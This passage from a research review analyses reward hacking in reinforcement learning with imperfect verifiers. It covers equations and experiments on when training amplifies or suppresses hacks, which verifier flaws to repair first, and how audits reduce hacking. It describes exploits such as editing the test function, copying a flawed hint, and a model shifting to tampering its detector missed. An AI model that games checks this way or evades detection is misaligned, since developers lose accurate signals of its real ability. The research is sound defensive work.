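| Answer | Before training | After training, exploit open | After training, exploit closed |
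|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Hack | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Other wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The probability of a correct answer rises in both cases, but by more with the exploit closed. As the penalty gets weaker, it approaches 0.67 with the exploit open and 1 with it closed. If the starting model never answers a problem correctly, the probability stays at zero, so closing the exploit can't help with that problem. The earlier GRPO example with no correct answers in the group gave the same result.

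In this ideal case, the model's hacks come from the starting model, and training doesn't favor them over correct answers. Zhang's results look much like this, since the share of reward going to wrong programs stayed roughly flat or fell slightly.

Tests for inheritance can mislead because q can rise across a set of problems even if the mix on each problem stays the same. Training raises acceptance most on problems where it started low, and hacks often make up more of the accepted answers on those problems. In the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen, this effect alone would raise the overall hacked share by 5.7 percentage points. A rising q is therefore weak evidence that training favors hacks, unless researchers also compare the mix problem by problem.

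### Two forces on the hacked share

Real training usually takes many small steps, often with little or no penalty, and these steps don't preserve the mix. Consider a model with separate, freely adjustable parameters for each problem. If it gives two accepted answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, then, apart from a constant factor:

rate of change of ln(π₁ ÷ π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

The verifier accepts both the correct answer and the hack. During training, whichever is more common pulls further ahead until V, the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to this problem, is close to 1. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time and hacks it 20% of the time, the correct answer's lead grows, while reversing those rates makes the hack's lead grow instead.

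This may help explain why Wu and Tang saw a return to hacking when honest solutions were scarce. It would also explain why easier problems protected some LeetCode models, since a model that often solves a problem starts out with correct answers more likely than the alternatives.

Moya and colleagues derive a more general equation for models that share parameters across problems. They divide answers into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, s is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters most quickly raises the logarithm of that group's probability. If z is ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), which rises and falls with q, then:

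rate of change of z = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The dot in the first term is a dot product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The double bars give the length of a vector.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, in which case learning to do the task works against hacking.

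The second term is hack bias. Hacks earn reward, so they contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers. Hack bias is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

The researchers tested the equation on a small simulated model that chose from 48 fixed answers to each of eight problems. They started every run with p at two thirds, but varied q and the leakage. The table shows both terms at the start of training.

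| Starting q | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correct answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose throughout |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fell throughout |
| 0.3 | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 0.3 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose throughout |

Three of these runs began with the same acceptance and hacked share, but correct answers kept rising in only one. Two language models that hack equally often at the start could likewise end up with very different abilities. Nobody has measured the leakage in the LeetCode or Countdown-Code experiments, so the equation might explain their results but can't yet predict them.

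The equation also assumes very small training steps and a fixed verifier. It applies only once the model produces some hacks, so it can't predict when a model will discover an exploit. That discovery was the deciding factor in Countdown-Code, where six of eight models never learned to hack without bad examples.

### Wrong answers accepted on many problems

A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem can make a wrong answer to another less or more likely. Li, Pandey and Chen work out when each happens.

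Suppose a model sometimes gives the wrong answer "37" to many different problems. On a problem where the verifier accepts 37, the answer earns 1, which is 1 − V above the average reward. Training there pushes 37 up. On a problem where the verifier rejects it, the answer earns 0, which is V below average, and training pushes it down. If the model gives 37 equally often on every problem, and learning carries over equally between them, the combined push is roughly proportional to:

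u − V

Here u is the share of problems on which the verifier accepts 37. If V is 0.5 and the verifier accepts 37 on three quarters of the problems, the push is +0.25. If it accepts 37 on only one problem in 64, the push is about −0.48. The threshold V rises as the model improves. Once V reaches 0.9, the push on an answer accepted on three quarters of the problems is −0.15. Training can therefore amplify a wrong answer early and suppress it later.

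In practice, the model won't give the answer equally often on every problem. Training on a problem where 37 is marked wrong can discourage that answer only if the model sometimes writes 37 there. So u should be a share weighted toward problems where the model tends to write the answer and those whose updates carry over most strongly.

The researchers tested this with a network of about 102,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate was the same in every run. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the correct answer 44% of the time, and about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong.

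Giving all 64 problems the same wrong answer, rather than a separate one for each, lowered average accuracy from 0.974 to 0.840. It also raised the average proportion of accepted answers that were wrong at the end of training from 2.5% to 16%, though one bad run accounts for much of that 16%. Across the ten runs with a shared wrong answer, the proportion ranged from 2% to 56%, and in half of them it ended below its starting level.

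The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At three times the rate used for these figures, training amplified the shared wrong answer in all ten runs but still suppressed the separate ones. At the two highest rates, it amplified both kinds of wrong answer.

The researchers tested whether shared parameters were responsible by giving each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed at 0.959 even when all 64 problems shared one. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in their small model. The formula is less reliable because it includes only one of the ways problems affect each other, and the other effects are about as large.

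Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that the same mechanism might reconcile the research on inherited and amplified hacking. Editing the test in Countdown-Code works on every puzzle, so training doesn't discourage it on any puzzle, unlike a bug that passes the tests for only one MBPP task. But they haven't tested this explanation on language models, and it doesn't fully fit Zhang's results. If it were right, training should suppress errors that pass the tests for few tasks, but Zhang found that their share stayed roughly flat in two of three model families. Two programs can also make the same kind of mistake with no text in common, which had no equivalent in the multiplication experiment.

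The mechanism is another reason to include tasks on which an exploit fails. A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point may have the opposite effect. When each multiplication problem had its own accepted wrong answer, a strong penalty of this kind lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. It preserved the original mix of answers, so training could not suppress the wrong ones.

### Which flaws to repair first

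Developers can rarely fix every flaw in a verifier, so it matters which ones they fix. Li, Pandey and Chen started with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to each multiplication problem. One was the same for all 64 problems, and the other was different for each. They tried two repairs, each removing 64 wrong acceptances.

| Repair | Accuracy at the standard learning rate |
|---|---|
| Stop accepting the shared wrong answer | 0.987 |
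| Stop accepting the 64 separate wrong answers | 0.909 |

The gap was 8 percentage points at the standard learning rate and 38 points at three times that rate. A model with separate parameters for each problem showed a gap of 6 points, so shared parameters explain most of the larger gap but perhaps little of the smaller one. The reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to prefer either.

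Fixing part of a flaw might make training worse. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses above and below the correct sum with one that accepted them on only one side. The second verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but models trained with it did worse at arithmetic, especially OLMo, probably because it consistently rewarded errors in the same direction.

Some frequent errors may not need to be fixed urgently. Arunkumar and colleagues found that removing one important rule from a security policy changed about 10% of its decisions. But a verifier based on that outdated policy preferred the worse of two explanations only about 4% of the time, compared with about 21% for the verifier that couldn't detect padding.

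All of this supports repairing widely usable exploits first, especially ones the model already uses. In the LeetCode environment, that means protecting the test function before improving the tests for individual problems. But current use shouldn't be the only guide, because in Egashira and colleagues' experiment with the word "python", the trigger was rare when training began and still led to a collapse.

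### Why the verifier's feedback isn't enough

To choose a repair, developers need to know which accepted answers are wrong, and they can't learn this from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues also proved that no method using only that record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers.

The proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, which make up 40% and 10% of the model's answers. In one world, A is correct and B is a hack, and in the other the reverse is true. The verifier accepts both either way, so the rewards and the training record are identical in the two worlds.

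If a method reduces B to 5% and raises A to 45%, it halves the hacks and increases the correct answers in the first world, but halves the correct answers and increases the hacks in the second. The method receives the same information in both worlds, so it can't behave differently in each. To succeed in both, it would have to lower B without lowering A and also lower A without lowering B, which is impossible. Random choices don't help because they contain no information about which answers are correct.

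The proof rules out a guarantee for every possible case, but a particular method can still work on a particular task, by luck or by using knowledge from outside the record. The judges in the LeetCode experiments had a general idea of what cheating looks like, and Wu and Tang's method used sentences describing shortcuts. The proof doesn't apply to these methods if that knowledge rules out one of the two worlds.

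The proof covers a penalty that only keeps a model close to its starting point. Such a penalty limits how far the hacking rate can move, but not whether it rises or falls. The penalty in *Correlated Proxies* has a guarantee because the paper's theory also assumes a known correlation between the proxy and the true reward, but a training record doesn't contain that correlation.

### What audits add

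An audit checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate h, the direction of parameter change that raises the share of hacks fastest. Changing the model's parameters in the opposite direction reduces hacking, but it might also reduce correct answers, because hacks and correct answers depend on the same parameters.

To avoid this, the researchers first remove any part of h that lies along g, the direction that raises acceptance fastest. The remaining direction, h⊥, has no immediate effect on p. Since every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, each reduction in hacks from this correction comes with an equal increase in correct answers. Hacks fall overall when:

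λ × ‖h⊥‖² > h · g

Here λ is the strength of the correction. The left side is how fast the correction reduces hacks, and the right side is how fast ordinary training increases them.

The guarantee requires accurate audits that cover all the hacks the model produces. Partial coverage can be enough if reducing the audited hacks also reduces the others. The correction must also stay strong enough as the model changes. Under these conditions, the hacked share after t units of training is at most:

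q(0) × e^(−λκt) + (D ÷ 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

κ is a lower limit on how effectively the correction acts on the hacked share, and D is an upper limit on the pressure toward hacking. If λκ is 1 and D is 0.2, the first term fades away and the limit settles at 0.05. Steady pressure toward hacking can therefore leave some hacks in place, though a stronger correction lowers the limit.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each task gives six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 122112 becomes 122121121221. The verifier checks only the last two digits. The prompt includes a hint with the right last two digits but at least one error elsewhere, so the model can earn reward by copying it.

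The researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on test problems for one mixture, averaged over five runs for each trained model.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
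| All accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| A quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Without audits, p rose from 0.695 to 0.994, q rose from 0.56 to 0.98, and correct answers almost disappeared. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers kept nearly all the benefit of full audits, with about 72 audits per run instead of about 293.

Removing the part of h along g made learning faster but didn't improve the final result. After five rounds of full auditing, models trained with this step solved 85.0% of a separate set of problems, compared with 65.6% for models trained without it. By the end, the simpler correction, which omits this step, was slightly ahead on the test problems, at 98.4% compared with 97.2%.

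These results are encouraging, but the task was easy to learn and the model had practiced correct solutions beforehand. Audits helped it choose a method it had already learned, and they might help much less on problems the model can't solve. The experiment also included no model trained with a verifier that checks every digit, so it doesn't show how close auditing came to an exploit-free baseline.

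### Spending a limited number of audits

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested limited audits in the LeetCode and Countdown-Code environments. They started with models that already hacked in about a quarter of their answers, then trained them for 40 more steps.

They audited the groups with the fewest accepted answers first, because GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly when little else in its group passes. If k of K answers pass and the rest fail in the ordinary way, each accepted answer gets an advantage of:

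√((K − 1)(K − k) ÷ (K × k))

This version divides by K − 1 when calculating the standard deviation. In a group of 16 answers, an undetected hack gets an advantage of +1.68 if four answers pass but only +0.56 if twelve pass.

The researchers also set the reward for each detected hack as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the reward for a pass is above it. In LeetCode, a pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a detected hack earned −2.5. If all the accepted answers in a group are hacks, this reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. Giving the hacks 0.5 instead would make every advantage zero.

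All the audited runs in this table used the same penalty and were allowed to check about a third of the accepted answers.

| Audits in LeetCode | Hacking in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual answers chosen at random | 46–56% |
| Groups chosen at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest accepted answers first | near zero |

Auditing the groups with few passes also took about half as many checks as auditing random groups, because the number of accepted answers fell as hacking disappeared. The size of the penalty mattered as well as the choice of groups. In another test, the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. Hacking stayed at 46% when a detected hack earned the same as a failure, but fell to 0.04% with the larger penalty.

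The effect on genuine performance was less consistent. In LeetCode, auditing groups with few passes made no detectable difference to accuracy on new problems compared with auditing random groups, even though the models audited at random hacked about half or more of those problems. Forty steps may have been too few for a difference to develop. In Countdown-Code, correct answers were 5.3 points higher when auditing groups with few passes than when auditing random groups, but the researchers compared the two with only one random seed.

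Countdown-Code also showed that two methods can suppress hacking equally well but produce models of different ability. Random audits are commonly combined with a larger correction for each detected hack, to make up for the hacks that weren't checked. When 28% of accepted answers are audited, this changes the reward for a detected hack from −0.8 to −5.94. The larger correction reduced hacking to below 1%, but the models solved 6.1 to 11.8 points fewer new problems than those whose audits began with low-pass groups. A full audit came within about two points of the low-pass method, so the loss probably came from the noise that large, infrequent corrections add to training. Moya and colleagues also enlarge their corrections when they audit only some answers, and warn that this can make the estimates noisy.

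Before training, Li, Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 problems to calculate whether the total advantage of hacks would be positive or negative under their audits. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign correctly predicted whether hacking would persist. Developers could use a similar calculation to decide how many answers to audit. In LeetCode, checking 20% of accepted answers stopped the hacking, but checking 10% left the hacking rate at 40–45%.

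The researchers assumed that the audits were reliable. If an audit misses one kind of hacking, training could push the model toward it, as happened when Ward and colleagues' model switched to the kind of tampering their detector didn't catch.
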